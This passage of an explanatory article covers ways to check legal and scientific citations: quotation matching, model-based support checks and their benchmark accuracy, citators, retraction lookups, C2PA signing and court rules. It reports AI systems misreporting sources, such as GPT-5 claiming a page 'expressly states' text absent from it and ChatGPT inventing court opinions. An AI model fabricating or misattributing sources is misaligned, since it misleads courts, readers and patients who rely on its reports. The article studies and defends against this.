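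Published match rates probably understate this problem. Imran and Solanky, for example, kept only papers whose text they could extract, and acknowledge that this biases their collection against scanned originals. Fuzzy matching is most useful here, as long as a person then compares the quotation with the page image, because no one can tell from the text alone whether the writer or the scanning software dropped a word.

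Transcripts of speech have similar errors, and official records also differ from what people said because editors tidy up the wording. McCammon (2025), in *TimeStampEval*, matched quotations from official written records to computer-generated transcripts. The best method used a fuzzy search to find likely passages, then a language model to examine only those. It improved accuracy by up to 50 percentage points and cut the cost of each correct answer by 87 to 96%. For quotations that should match word for word, McCammon recommends not using a language model.

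The same method could find the testimony behind a quotation in an appeal brief when the only transcript is computer-generated. A lawyer should still listen to the recording before relying on the exact words.

### Translations and paraphrases

If an English brief quotes a Thai judgment in translation, searching the judgment for the quotation will find nothing, however accurate the translation is. The simplest remedy is for the author to include the original Thai in a footnote. The program can search for the Thai, and someone who reads both languages can check the translation. If the author used a published translation, that translation is the source and the program should search it instead. Translating the judgment again by machine and comparing the results is a poor substitute, because two good translations of a sentence can share few words.

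A paraphrase has no quotation to match, so the lawyer described earlier who deleted his quotation marks would have passed this check. A court or journal could close this gap by requiring a supporting quotation, in a footnote or a separate file, for every paraphrased claim that matters. This would be tedious for people but is now easy for AI systems. In the test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 11 of the 14 models attached at least one matching quotation to more than 90% of their claims when told to do so.

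## Checking that the source supports the claim

Suppose page 647 of *Harlow*, the imaginary freight case, reads: "Denby contends that silence alone is not assent. Between strangers that may be so, but these parties had dealt with each other for nine years, and Denby's silence was acceptance." A brief that quotes "silence alone is not assent" and cites page 647 passes every check described so far. The case exists, its name and numbers match, the saved copy has the right hash, and a search finds the quoted words on the cited page. But those words are the losing side's argument, which the court rejected.

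Westlaw's research tool made a similar mistake when it presented a company's announcement about *Second Life* as the court's view. Catching this requires a *support check*, in which a person or a model reads the passage and judges whether it supports the claim.

### Kinds of distortion

| Kind | In the source | In the citing text | What a checker has to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated | The drug "may" shorten recovery | The drug shortens recovery | The sentence |
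| Out of context | A rule, then an exception that decides the case | The rule alone | The surrounding paragraphs |
| Wrong speaker | A party's argument or a dissenting judge's view | "The court held ..." | Enough to see whose view it is |
| Wrong population | A result for hospital patients | The same result for everyone | The description of who or what was studied |
| No longer valid | A ruling since overruled, or a finding since retracted | The ruling or finding, as if current | A record outside the source |

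The fourth kind can be dangerous. In one test, GPT-4 with web search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for an older type of defibrillator. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), the source GPT-4 cited covered only a newer type, which uses lower currents.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, also grade distortions by severity. They count a citation as a major error if the source is off the topic, never discusses the claim, contradicts it, or gives different figures. The error is minor if the source supports part of the claim but the author overstates it. A journal that follows up only major errors would miss many citations of the 1980 opioid letter. These would be minor errors, because the letter did report that addiction was rare and the citing authors only left out the restriction to hospital patients.

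### From a sentence to a verdict

An automated support check first splits the text into claims. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which describes a way to train research agents, gives the example "A launched in 2024 and raised $10 million." A source that gives just the launch date supports only the first half of that sentence, so the program has to check the two halves separately.

The checker also has to work out which words the citation covers. If a brief states that silence is not assent, cites *Harlow*, and adds "so the old rate applies here", the last part is the lawyer's own conclusion. A checker that looks for that conclusion in *Harlow* will reject a good citation. He, Wu and colleagues therefore have a model remove whatever the citing author added and rewrite the rest as a plain statement about the source.

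The program then fetches the relevant passage. In *Lab Notes*, Sadeghi and Khajavi describe *CiteVerify*, a checker for AI-written physics reports. A model first compares the claim with the cited paper's abstract. If the abstract doesn't settle the matter, the program looks for relevant passages in the full text. The whole process takes about five seconds per citation.

Next, a model gives a verdict. *CiteVerify* uses three verdicts: the source supports the claim, contradicts it, or provides insufficient evidence. In the medical guideline test described earlier, Zhang and colleagues separate full from partial support, which is useful because overstated claims usually have some basis. The instructions normally tell the model to use only the supplied text, not what it learned in training.

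Finally, the program sends doubtful cases to a person. It can find them by asking several models and seeing where they disagree. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, had six models judge 624 pairs of claims and web pages. The models disagreed about whether the page supported the claim in 115 pairs (18%), and a human reviewer settled those. Each model matched the reviewer's answer on only 43 to 67% of these pairs, so human review was worthwhile.

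### How much of the source to supply

The model's verdict on *Harlow* depends on how much of the text it is given. The quoted words alone support the brief. The preceding words, "Denby contends that", show that the quotation is only Denby's argument and doesn't support a claim about the law, and the rest of the paragraph shows that the source contradicts the brief.

An abstract is often not enough to show whether a paper supports a claim. *RefVerifier* (2026) notes that several well-known benchmarks test scientific claims against abstracts only. Abstracts tend to state the main finding and leave its limits to the body of the paper. *CiteVerify* reads further only when the abstract is inconclusive, so it stops before reaching those limits if the abstract seems to support an overstated claim.

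But access to the full text doesn't help much if the program picks the wrong sentences. He, Wu and colleagues trained nine small models to judge citations and varied the evidence the models received. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for accurate citations, minor errors and major errors, where 1 is perfect.

| Evidence supplied | Average score |
|---|---|
| The abstract | 0.44 |
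| Sentences a model picked from the full text, using the original claim | 0.44 |
| Sentences a model picked from the full text, using the rewritten claim | 0.55 |
| Sentences that human experts picked | 0.55 |

The full text was no better than the abstract until the program searched it with a cleaned-up version of the claim. The sentences the model chose then worked as well as those the experts chose. The search accounts for most of the cost because a model has to read the entire paper, but the total is only about 1.2 cents per citation.

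Another option is to give the judging model the whole document. This works well for court opinions with current models, but they can still miss when a view is attributed to the wrong judge. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models complete opinions from New York's highest court. Some of the test claims attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge, or the reverse. The models judged 86% of these claims correctly on average, and two models judged only 77% correctly. The average was 96% for claims that stated the opposite outcome. A legal checker could reduce this problem by labelling each passage as majority, concurrence or dissent before giving it to the model.

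### How accurate the checkers are

SourceCheckup, a system from Stanford, was an early attempt to measure how often cited sources support AI answers to medical questions. Doctors judged whether the sources backed hundreds of statements from those answers. GPT-4 then judged the same kind of material and agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other, so the researchers used it to check more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. About 30% of the statements by the best system, GPT-4 with web search, had no support in the sources it gave.

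The best legal results come from Demir and Canbaz. Their benchmark has 3,396 short case descriptions of the kind lawyers put in brackets after a citation. A quarter are accurate, half contradict the opinion, and a quarter add something that isn't in it. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, and the worst, Llama 3.3 70B, was right 81% of the time. All the models were worse at detecting missing support than contradiction. Llama accepted 49% of the claims that the opinion didn't address.

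In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Apurv Verma of Bloomberg took real citations from court opinions and briefs and altered some of them. In some, he replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. In others, he changed only the page, to test whether the model would detect that the new page didn't support the sentence. For example, a court had quoted a line about analysing statements "in context", and the altered citation led to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed to the page a sentence about context that wasn't there.

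Leung and colleagues tested eight models on a long report about 25 subjects, from black holes to sourdough. They had altered about 60% of its claims, using 19 types of changes, such as changing a date or swapping cause and effect. One altered claim was that a Taylor series is a finite sum, but the cited textbook page defined it as infinite.

| Test | Text supplied | Bad citations caught | Good citations wrongly flagged |
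|---|---|---|---|
| Demir and Canbaz, 7 models | Whole opinion | 81–97% | 0–11% |
| Verma, wrong case in court opinions, 14 set-ups | Cited page or case | 95–100% | 4–44% |
| Verma, wrong page in court opinions | Cited page | 37–61% | 4–44% |
| Verma, wrong page in briefs | Cited page | 52–83% | 5–52% |
| Leung and colleagues, 8 models | Web page | 86% to nearly 100%, by type of alteration | 18–47% |

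The false positive rates differ so much partly because the models were given different instructions. Leung and colleagues told their models to fail a claim if any of its facts were missing from the page. Verma also tested stricter instructions, which told models to confirm that the cited page itself supported the claim. With these, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 52% of the wrong pages in court opinions instead of 37%, and its false positive rate rose only from 4% to 5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 78% instead of 59%, but its false positive rate tripled to 36%. Most of the models rejected more good citations as well as more bad ones.

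Most of Verma's altered citations included a quotation, and when GPT-5 wrongly accepted one of these, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. A checker should therefore run the plain text search first and ask a model only about citations that pass.

All these tests use planted errors, and real ones seem to be harder to find. He, Wu and colleagues collected 1,444 citations from published information science papers, and three experts labelled them. The best automated set-ups reached a macro F1 of 0.69. Even when people had prepared the claim and picked the evidence, the best model scored only 0.75. Demir and Canbaz's models scored between 0.75 and 0.97 on the same measure. The scores on real citations are rough because they come from just 144 test citations, and information science papers may be harder to judge than opinions. I still expect results on a real brief to fall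 short of the 97%.

### The September 2026 report on medical citations

This autumn, Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reported that an automated checker caught 60 of 62 bad references, and described the typical error as a real paper cited for a claim it never made. That figure mostly doesn't measure whether sources support the claims they are cited for, though it looks as if it does. In the underlying study, a medRxiv preprint, Shin, Lee and colleagues had three models with web search write 270 reviews on cardiology topics, then compared the 8,050 references with PubMed. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's.

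In 77% of the bad references, the PubMed number was valid but belonged to a different article. These count here as wrong details, and comparing the title with PubMed's record would expose them without anyone reading the paper. The checker also wrongly flagged only about 3 of 208 good references. That is an excellent result for matching references to records, but we can infer little from it about how often a checker would catch a real, correctly identified paper that doesn't support the claim.

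### Experts disagree too

A checker can't match the experts more closely than the experts' own labels allow. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 90% of citations and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. The three experts who labelled the information science citations reached a kappa of about 0.75 after several rounds of practice and revised guidelines. In Verma's study, three legal analysts all agreed on 9 of 10 citations from court opinions and 8 of 10 from briefs. That sample is tiny, but it also suggests that a noticeable share of citations are open to argument.

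Demir and Canbaz's 97% doesn't break this ceiling, because the labels came from the instructions used to write the claims, not from experts' opinions. A model was told to make each claim accurate, contradictory or unsupported. That model was apparently the same Gemini model that later came first, which may have helped its score.

The SourceCheckup comparison is also less impressive than it sounds, because a model can agree with the doctors' majority more often than the doctors agree with each other without being any better than a doctor. Suppose three doctors each judge 85% of statements correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them will agree about 75% of the time. A model that is also right 85% of the time will agree with the majority about 81% of the time, because the majority vote removes many individual mistakes.

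### People's own record

Authors were distorting citations long before AI. Medical researchers have studied the problem for decades under the name "quotation errors", which covers any reference that doesn't support the author's claim, with or without quotation marks. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 such studies and estimated that 25.4% of citations had an error (95% confidence interval 19.5% to 32.4%) and 11.9% had a major one. The lowest estimate for all errors was 6.7%. The same researchers' larger review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), gives a more current rate, based on 46 studies and 32,000 citations.

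A quarter is a lot. The best research agent in the test by Onweller and colleagues had support for 77% of its claims, about the same as these human authors, although the standards for judging support differed.

Even papers about citation checking can misreport their sources. Eswaran and colleagues write that SourceCheckup found 50 to 90% of *citations* were not fully supported, and that human annotators verified this. Stanford HAI reports similar figures for whole *answers*, which fail if even one statement lacks support, and says a model made most of the judgements. Eswaran and colleagues cite a real, relevant paper and don't quote it, so only checking whether it supports their claim could catch the error. He, Wu and colleagues would call this a major error because it misreports a figure.

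Support checks are more practical than their false positive rates suggest because the human error rate is high. In 100 citations from medical papers, about 25 would be bad. A checker that caught them all and wrongly flagged 18 to 47% of the rest would raise 14 to 35 false alarms, so roughly 40 to 65% of its flags would be right. About 9% of flags from the best existence checker on arXiv papers were right.

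### One model judging another

A model checking a bad citation may accept it for the same reason that a similar model wrote it. The usual reply is that judging a supplied passage is much easier than recalling one. A model that has never seen *Harlow* can only guess what page 647 contains, but it can read the page if someone supplies it. *LegalCiteBench* (2026), which tests models on legal citations without giving them the sources, found that telling models to abstain when unsure made some of them fabricate less but didn't make their citations more accurate. A copy of the page would give a model the missing information, which an instruction to abstain can't do.

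I think the reply is right about most errors, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Demir and Canbaz point out that only 8 of their 3,396 claims were misjudged by all seven models, and they suggest letting several models vote. But four or more models misjudged 158 of the claims, when their individual error rates would predict about 4 if their mistakes were independent. A majority vote could therefore be wrong on up to 4.7% of the claims, while the best model alone was wrong on about 3%.

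The models make some of the same mistakes partly because they rely on the same background knowledge. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion cited the statute only by number, but most of the models accepted the claim based on background knowledge of what the statute covers. The benchmark counts this as an error, though many lawyers would accept the claim too. Relying on background knowledge does harm when a model cites a case with a special rule but states the general one from memory, as described earlier. A second model relying on the same general rule may then accept the citation.

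Using a model from another company doesn't guarantee an independent check. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed 93.6% of the time, more than any other pair Leung and colleagues compared, though some of that agreement comes from both models being right. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference in accuracy on factual support between any of the eight models.

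A better safeguard is to make the judging model copy out the words that support the claim, then search the page for them with an ordinary program. About two-thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted in Verma's study came with an explanation that the page "expressly states" something it didn't contain. A search would have shown that those explanations were false. It wouldn't help with *Harlow*, where the words are on the page, so the model should also have to name whose view they express.

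### Does the source still stand?

A support check can't catch a citation to an opinion that is no longer good law, because a later ruling doesn't change the opinion's text. None of the legal tests above covers this.

Lawyers use a *citator*, a service that lists the later decisions citing a case and labels how each one treated it, for example as followed, distinguished, criticised or overruled. The best known are Shepard's (part of Lexis) and KeyCite (part of Westlaw). Editors and software go through new opinions and add the labels, and a coloured symbol beside the case warns if later decisions have treated it negatively.

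A program can't reject every case with a red symbol, because a later court may have overruled only one of an opinion's five points, leaving the other four as good law. The program has to find the later decision and check whether it affects the point in the brief. This is another support check, and it may be a hard one. Preliminary experiments by Verma suggest that models may be even worse at spotting a swap between two closely connected cases, such as one that criticises the other, than at spotting a wrong page. A citator can also miss a ruling that undermines a case without naming it.

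A program can check every DOI in a reference list against the Retraction Watch database within seconds. The database is the largest record of retracted research papers, and Crossref distributes it free. A person needs to review any match, because an author may cite a retracted paper to discuss the retraction.

The lookup reliably catches only papers that a journal has already retracted, and journals are slow to retract. *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper suggesting a link between a vaccine and autism in 1998 and fully retracted it in 2010, so a retraction check would have passed the paper for twelve years. Courts and journals also issue new decisions and notices while a document is in preparation, so the author should repeat both lookups on the day of filing or publication.

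## Signing the finished document with a C2PA manifest

The checks described so far produce hashes of sources, positions of quotations, and verdicts on whether a passage supports a claim. For readers to use these records, the author has to deliver them with the document in a form that makes any change detectable. The best-developed standard for this comes from C2PA, a coalition that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. C2PA designed its provenance manifests mainly for photos and videos, but software can also attach them to PDFs, web pages and plain text.

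### What is in a manifest

C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the standard, describes a manifest as a set of assertions, a claim that lists them, and a signature on the claim. Version 2.4 has the same parts and adds ways to attach a manifest to text.

An *assertion* is a labelled statement about the file. One might record that a photographer cropped a picture, and another might hold a thumbnail of it.

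The *claim* lists the assertions and gives the hash of each, so changing one letter of an assertion produces a mismatch. It also identifies the program that made it and sorts the assertions into two lists. "Created" assertions come from the signer, who is responsible for them. "Gathered" assertions come from elsewhere, such as a person typing into a form, and C2PA does not attribute them to the signer. A citation typed in by a lawyer would normally count as gathered, so a valid signature would not mean that the signer vouched for it.

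The *signature* covers the claim. Because the claim contains every assertion's hash, one signature protects them all.

One assertion has to tie the manifest to the file, normally with a hash of the file's contents. The manifest usually sits inside the file, and a hash can't cover the bytes where it will be stored, so the signing program skips those bytes and records which ones it skipped. If it skipped any others, a validator (a program that checks manifests) reports this, because somebody could change them without changing the hash.

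*Ingredients* are earlier files used to make a new one. When an editor combines two signed photos, the software normally copies both old manifests into the new file, and it must check them and record the results. An ingredient with no manifest is marked "unknown provenance", which does not count as a failure.

The signature should also have a trusted timestamp. Without one, the manifest stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires or its issuer revokes it.

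Finally, a validator needs a list of issuers whose certificates it will accept. C2PA publishes a *trust list* of organisations that issue certificates to signers, and a separate one for timestamping services. Users can add other issuers, so a court could add a bar association that issued certificates to its members.

Since version 2.0, released in January 2024, C2PA's own trust list has been meant for certificates issued to hardware and software. That version also removed the fields that identified people. A valid manifest on a brief would therefore usually name a word processor or citation program rather than the lawyer. A separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, publishes an add-on for naming people and organisations.

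### What a failed check means

C2PA grades manifests at three levels. A *well-formed* manifest follows the format's rules. A *valid* manifest also has a signature that matches the claim, made with a certificate that was in date and that the validator has not found to be revoked. A *trusted* manifest is a valid one whose certificate leads back to a trust list. The validator also checks the file's own hash.

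These are the failures that a reader of a signed brief would be most likely to see:

| Code | What the validator found | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| `assertion.dataHash.mismatch` | The file doesn't match its recorded hash | Somebody edited the file, or the manifest belongs to another file |
| `assertion.hashedURI.mismatch` | An assertion doesn't match its hash in the claim | Somebody changed a statement, such as a quotation record, after signing |
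| `claimSignature.mismatch` | The signature doesn't fit the claim | Somebody changed the claim, or the file is damaged |
| `claimSignature.outsideValidity` | The certificate was not in date | The signer used an old certificate, or left out the timestamp |
| `signingCredential.untrusted` | The certificate doesn't lead to any accepted list | A forger signed it, or an honest firm with no listed certificate |
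| `signingCredential.ocsp.revoked` | The issuer has revoked the certificate | Somebody stole the key, or the signing product had a fault |
| `ingredient.manifest.mismatch` | An earlier file's manifest doesn't match its recorded hash | Somebody changed that file's history |
| `manifest.inaccessible` | The manifest is on another computer that didn't supply it | The link is dead, or the reader is offline |

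No single validation failure proves fraud. Even when a hash doesn't match, according to C2PA, the validator can't distinguish an edited file from one matched with the wrong manifest.

A validation report can also look more reassuring than it should. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification*, a companion to version 2.4, gives an example in which five checks succeed: the certificate was in date, the signature is valid, two assertions match their hashes, and the file matches its hash. But the signer isn't on a trust list, and the editing history doesn't begin as the rules require. Anyone can make their own certificate and pass those five checks, so the trust result matters more to a court than the five successes combined.

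Revocation is also a weak point, because a validator may skip the online check for revoked certificates and still report the manifest as valid, with only an informational note. A court that uses these manifests should configure its software to require the check.

### Three ways to attach a manifest to text

Plain text is awkward to sign because, unlike an image file, it has no room for extra data that viewers ignore. Encypher, a company that says it wrote C2PA's text specification, publishes software for the three methods in version 2.4.

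| Method | Where the manifest goes | What the hash covers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | In invisible characters at the end | The visible text, with accented letters stored in one standard way |
| Structured text, such as source code, Markdown or XML | In a marked block inside a comment or header, which holds the manifest or its address | The file's bytes exactly as stored |
| HTML | In an element in the page's head, which holds the manifest or, preferably, its address | The page's bytes exactly as stored |

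The first method uses *variation selectors*, invisible characters that normally select which form of the preceding symbol a font shows. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so each selector can stand for one byte. A 10-kilobyte manifest would add about 10,000 invisible characters to the text. In UTF-8 they would take up roughly 39 kilobytes, several times as much as a short article.

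The advantage of this method is that the manifest can survive copying and pasting. *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for another program that uses it, notes that the standard recommends the method only if no other is feasible.

The second method is easier to see. In a Python file, the block is a comment like this:

```
# -----BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST----- address of the manifest -----END C2PA MANIFEST-----
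```

*c2pa-structured-text* lists comment styles for many other formats, including SQL, CSS and video subtitles. A researcher who drafts a paper in Markdown could embed a manifest in a comment. But a program that converts the draft to PDF would normally drop the comment and its manifest. To keep a record of the draft, the program would have to make a new manifest that lists the draft as an ingredient.

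*c2pa_html* explains that saving an HTML page again from a program that rewrites its code breaks the hash by design, even if the page looks the same. Many news sites build a new page for each visitor, so they would have to sign every copy separately. A publisher could more easily sign one fixed version of each article and ask people to cite that.

### Copying, editing and stripping

The plain text method works poorly for quotations because the hash covers the whole text and the invisible characters that hold the manifest come at the end. A paragraph copied from the middle has no manifest. Copying the last paragraph may bring along the manifest for the whole text, but the hash check will then fail because the other paragraphs are missing. Pasting two complete signed texts into one document gives it two manifests, which is also a validation failure.

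The invisible characters could also cause a quotation checker to reject a genuine quotation. If a lawyer pasted them into a brief along with a source's last sentence, an exact search would find no match. A checker should remove them when it normalises the text.

Small edits also change the hash and invalidate the manifest. A word processor does this when it converts straight quotation marks to curly ones, because Unicode normalization, the standard step for handling accented letters, doesn't convert them back.

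Retyping the text removes the manifest, as does any program that deletes invisible characters, and the result looks like text that was never signed. C2PA's partial remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest elsewhere and find it again through a *soft binding*, such as a fingerprint computed from the content. *c2pa-text-binding*, a toolkit for this, is designed for fingerprinting methods that give each match a confidence score between 0 and 1. A soft binding helps to trace where a text came from, but like the fuzzy matching described earlier, a fingerprint that tolerates small edits may also match a version with a "not" deleted. C2PA therefore forbids using a soft binding in place of the exact hash.

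### Objections at Unicode

Some people who maintain the Unicode standard objected to the invisible characters. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, raised the method with the Unicode Technical Committee on 13 January. They argue that C2PA uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors, though they admit that the relevant chapter doesn't explicitly mention conformance.

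The committee had recently looked at a proposal for two invisible characters that would mark AI use. It broadly agreed with its advisers that such information belongs in markup and that invisible control characters can disrupt searching and display. Unicode has already deprecated or abandoned several similar ideas, including invisible language tags.

That objection only partly applies here. Constable and Hadley concede that C2PA's design is unlikely to harm searching or display. They ask whether Unicode's rules are clear enough and whether the two organisations should work together more closely, but they make no recommendations.

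The dispute matters in practice to anyone who hopes to sign text this way. Software that deletes stray variation selectors also deletes the manifests, and its developer can cite the Unicode rules to defend this.

### PDF

Most filings and papers are PDFs, which can contain a manifest, but changes made after signing are a problem. The US federal courts' filing system, for example, prints a case number and date across the top of each page.

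Whether the manifest survives depends on how the program saves the change. PDF software can append changes to the end of the file and leave the original bytes alone. C2PA allows one set of manifests per appended section, and an earlier set remains valid after a later change. A reader could then confirm what the lawyer signed, although that signature wouldn't cover the court's stamp. If the program rewrites the whole file, the hash will probably no longer match or the manifest will be lost. Printing and scanning the brief removes the manifest.

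Lawyers also merge briefs with their exhibits. If the merging program left two sets of manifests in the same section of the merged file, a validator would proceed as if it had found none.

The cleanest solution would be for the court to sign its stamped copy and list the filed brief as an ingredient. Readers could then see which version came from the lawyer and which from the court.

Saved sources need more care, because writing a manifest into a PDF that the Government Publishing Office has signed would alter an official document. C2PA allows the manifest to be stored in a separate file instead. A validator that finds no manifest inside `harlow.pdf` should look for a `.c2pa` file beside it.

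### A brief that carries its sources

C2PA defines no assertion for citations or quotations. The standard assertions in version 2.3 cover such things as thumbnails, edits, ingredients, fonts and depth maps. But any organisation can define its own under its internet domain name, so a citation program could use a manifest like this one for the brief that quotes *Harlow*:

```
assertions
  c2pa.actions.v2           how the brief was made
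  c2pa.hash.data            hash of brief.pdf, without this manifest
  c2pa.ingredient.v3        harlow.pdf (no manifest of its own)
  org.example.quotation
      source file hash      9c41e0b7...
      extracted text hash   52d8fa13...
      positions             18204 to 18231
      quotation             "silence alone is not assent"
      place in the brief    page 4
claim                       hash of each assertion above
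signature                   made with the citation program's key
timestamp                   4 December 2026, 16:40 UTC
```

The quotation's record repeats the source's hash because C2PA lets software identify an unsigned source by almost any method, including ones that don't involve a hash. A second quotation would have the same label with `__1` added.

A court's program would first validate the manifest, which would show that nobody had changed the brief or the quotation records since 16:40. It would then fetch *Harlow* from the court's own site and run the existence check, the quotation search and the support check as before. Those steps are still necessary, but the manifest makes them easier because the program no longer has to pick citations out of the prose or guess that "Dep't" means "Department". An unsigned list of citations in a separate file would give most of that benefit. The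 signature adds protection against later changes and evidence of which program made the list.

The program would also have to compare the list with the brief, because a lawyer could leave a doubtful case out of the manifest and still cite it in the text.

If the citation program searched `harlow.pdf` itself and found the quotation, the program's maker could reasonably vouch for that result and list the record as "created". If the lawyer pasted the quotation into a box, the record should be listed as "gathered", and a reader should give it no more weight than the lawyer's word.

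The ingredient is the weakest line in the sketch. A court's PDF may carry a government signature, but that is an ordinary PDF signature, not a C2PA manifest. A C2PA validator would therefore report "unknown provenance" for both the genuine opinion and a *Harlow* written by a chatbot. Ingredients would help against forged sources only if courts and publishers attached C2PA manifests to their own documents, or if the citation program also checked the PDF signature and recorded the result.

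Lawyers may also object that a full list of ingredients could show the other side which documents a lawyer had consulted, including confidential ones. The software should list only the sources that the brief cites.

General-purpose viewers wouldn't interpret any of this. When software converts a manifest to readable JSON, C2PA even allows it to show an organisation's own assertions as empty. Courts, or the companies that sell them software, would have to agree on the fields and build a viewer that displays them.

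No AI product, publisher or court seems to sign its citations with a C2PA manifest yet. C2PA reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of its standard, but the uses it describes are for photos, videos and other media.

### A valid signature on a false brief

The lawyers in *Mata* could have signed their brief with a C2PA manifest, listed ChatGPT's six fake opinions as ingredients and passed every check.

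A missing manifest proves nothing, because almost no honest brief has one today and anyone with something to hide can delete theirs. Its absence would be informative only if a court required manifests from everyone, and even then the rule would mostly catch lawyers whose software is too old to add one.

Signing products can also fail. In September 2025 the camera maker Nikon reportedly suspended its image authentication service and revoked its certificates after a photographer got a Z6 III to sign a picture it had not taken. If the reports are right, the camera's software signed an image it should have rejected, and no key was stolen.

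Revoking the certificate after a fault like that can't separate existing forgeries from honest signatures. C2PA intends a timestamped manifest to stay valid indefinitely if the certificate was valid at signing. If the issuer revokes the certificate from the day it learns of the fault, earlier forgeries still pass, but revoking it from the beginning also invalidates every honest user's signatures. A bug in a citation program's quotation search would leave courts with the same choice, possibly for thousands of briefs.

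*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a short paper that summarises a longer technical study, concludes that C2PA is promising but that nobody should yet rely on it for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosures. It warns that relying on it too soon may mislead users, platforms and policymakers.

### The case for accountability

C2PA answers the complaint about false statements by saying that it never set out to certify truth. Under its guiding principles, a validator should check only that provenance data belongs to the file, is correctly formed and has not been tampered with, and should not judge whether the data is "good" or "bad". Readers then know who signed and can decide how far to believe that signer.

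That is a fair answer for a photograph that reaches a newspaper from a stranger, but it is much less useful for a legal brief, because courts already know who filed it. In US federal courts a lawyer has to sign every brief and is answerable for what it says, and nobody doubted who was responsible in any of the court cases described earlier. Accountability also did not stop those lawyers from citing fabricated sources, because many of them believed that their citations were real.

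A signed history could still settle arguments about how an error got into a document. In *Flycatcher*, for example, Feldman suggested that his AI checking programs might have introduced the fake cases. If each program had signed a manifest for its version, with the previous version as an ingredient, the court could have compared the drafts and seen where each fake case first appeared. Feldman would have needed to keep the drafts, since a manifest records a file's hash and history but usually not its full text.

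Journals could use the same kind of record. Copilot corrupted the references in the retracted PNAS commentary during formatting, according to its authors, and signed versions from before and after that step would have supported their account.

### EU rules on marking AI output

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires a different kind of mark. Companies that provide AI systems must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read and detect. Those who use AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply with the marking rule.

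The Act doesn't prescribe C2PA, but a manifest can record that AI generated a file. Constable and Hadley suspect that the deadline helped drive the work on plain text. They also report that Microsoft, a founder of C2PA, would argue that the marking rule shouldn't cover plain text.

Their paper contains a citation error that no signature would detect. It cites Article 99 of the Act for a maximum fine of €35 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but Article 99 sets €15 million or 3% for breaking the marking rules and €35 million or 7% for using AI in ways that the Act bans.

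A label of AI origin doesn't help a reader check sources either. A brief may carry the label even though the lawyer who used AI checked every citation, and a lawyer who invents a case without AI produces a brief with no label. At most, a clerk with too many briefs to check could start with the labelled ones, but that would encourage lawyers to remove the labels, which takes a few seconds in plain text.

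## Checking at the receiving end: courts, journals and conferences

A lawyer or researcher who has just read a source can check a citation to it in a minute or two. A clerk or editor has to find the source first, and may search for a long time if it doesn't exist. Glynn (2025), in *Guarding against artificial intelligence–hallucinated citations*, points out that proving a real reference exists is usually trivial, while proving that an invented one doesn't can be impossible. Checking therefore takes the least work before submission, but many people who submit false citations skip it and leave the work to someone else. In one Texas case, according to Bloomberg Government, a brief cited only one real case, which the other side had supplied.

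### Making the filer vouch for the citations

Most court rules on this subject work through the filer's signature. In No. SC2026-0673, the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) changed its rules in May 2026 so that, from 15 June, anyone who signs a court document represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule also covers people without lawyers. If the representation is false, a judge can impose anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer notice and a chance to be heard.

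Signers represent only to the best of their knowledge and belief that there are good grounds for the document. The new clause lacks that qualification, so even an honest mistake breaks the rule, though the judge may choose not to punish it. "Accurately cited" presumably rules out wrong names and page numbers, but the court didn't explain whether it also rules out citing a real case for something it doesn't hold.

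Several Florida circuits had made filers disclose AI use and certify accuracy, each in its own way. A companion order now forbids lower courts from imposing such requirements.

New York also decided against mandatory disclosure. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) lets judges adopt a model rule for anyone who uses AI to prepare a court paper. By signing the paper, that person certifies that they have reviewed it and that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. The model rule warns filers that AI can invent citations. The text of Florida's rule doesn't mention AI, so a person without a lawyer could read it and still not know why the rule matters.

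By the end of 2025, at least 300 US judges had orders or local rules on AI, according to the National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025). The article argues that certification is redundant because Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already makes anyone who signs a filing vouch for its legal basis after a reasonable inquiry. That seems right about lawyers, since one who signs a brief without reading the cases is unlikely to start reading them because of an added certification.

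Some courts are more specific about what checking involves. Guidelines from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma, updated in January 2026, require a human to verify cited authority and treat automated output alone as insufficient, so a lawyer there couldn't rely on a clean report from a citation checker alone. The guidelines also forbid "materially inaccurate descriptions of legal authority", which covers distorted citations. The 16th Circuit Court of Missouri warns that if a filing contains invented citations or misstates the law, with or without AI, the court will issue an order to explain why it shouldn't impose sanctions.

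### Links and copies

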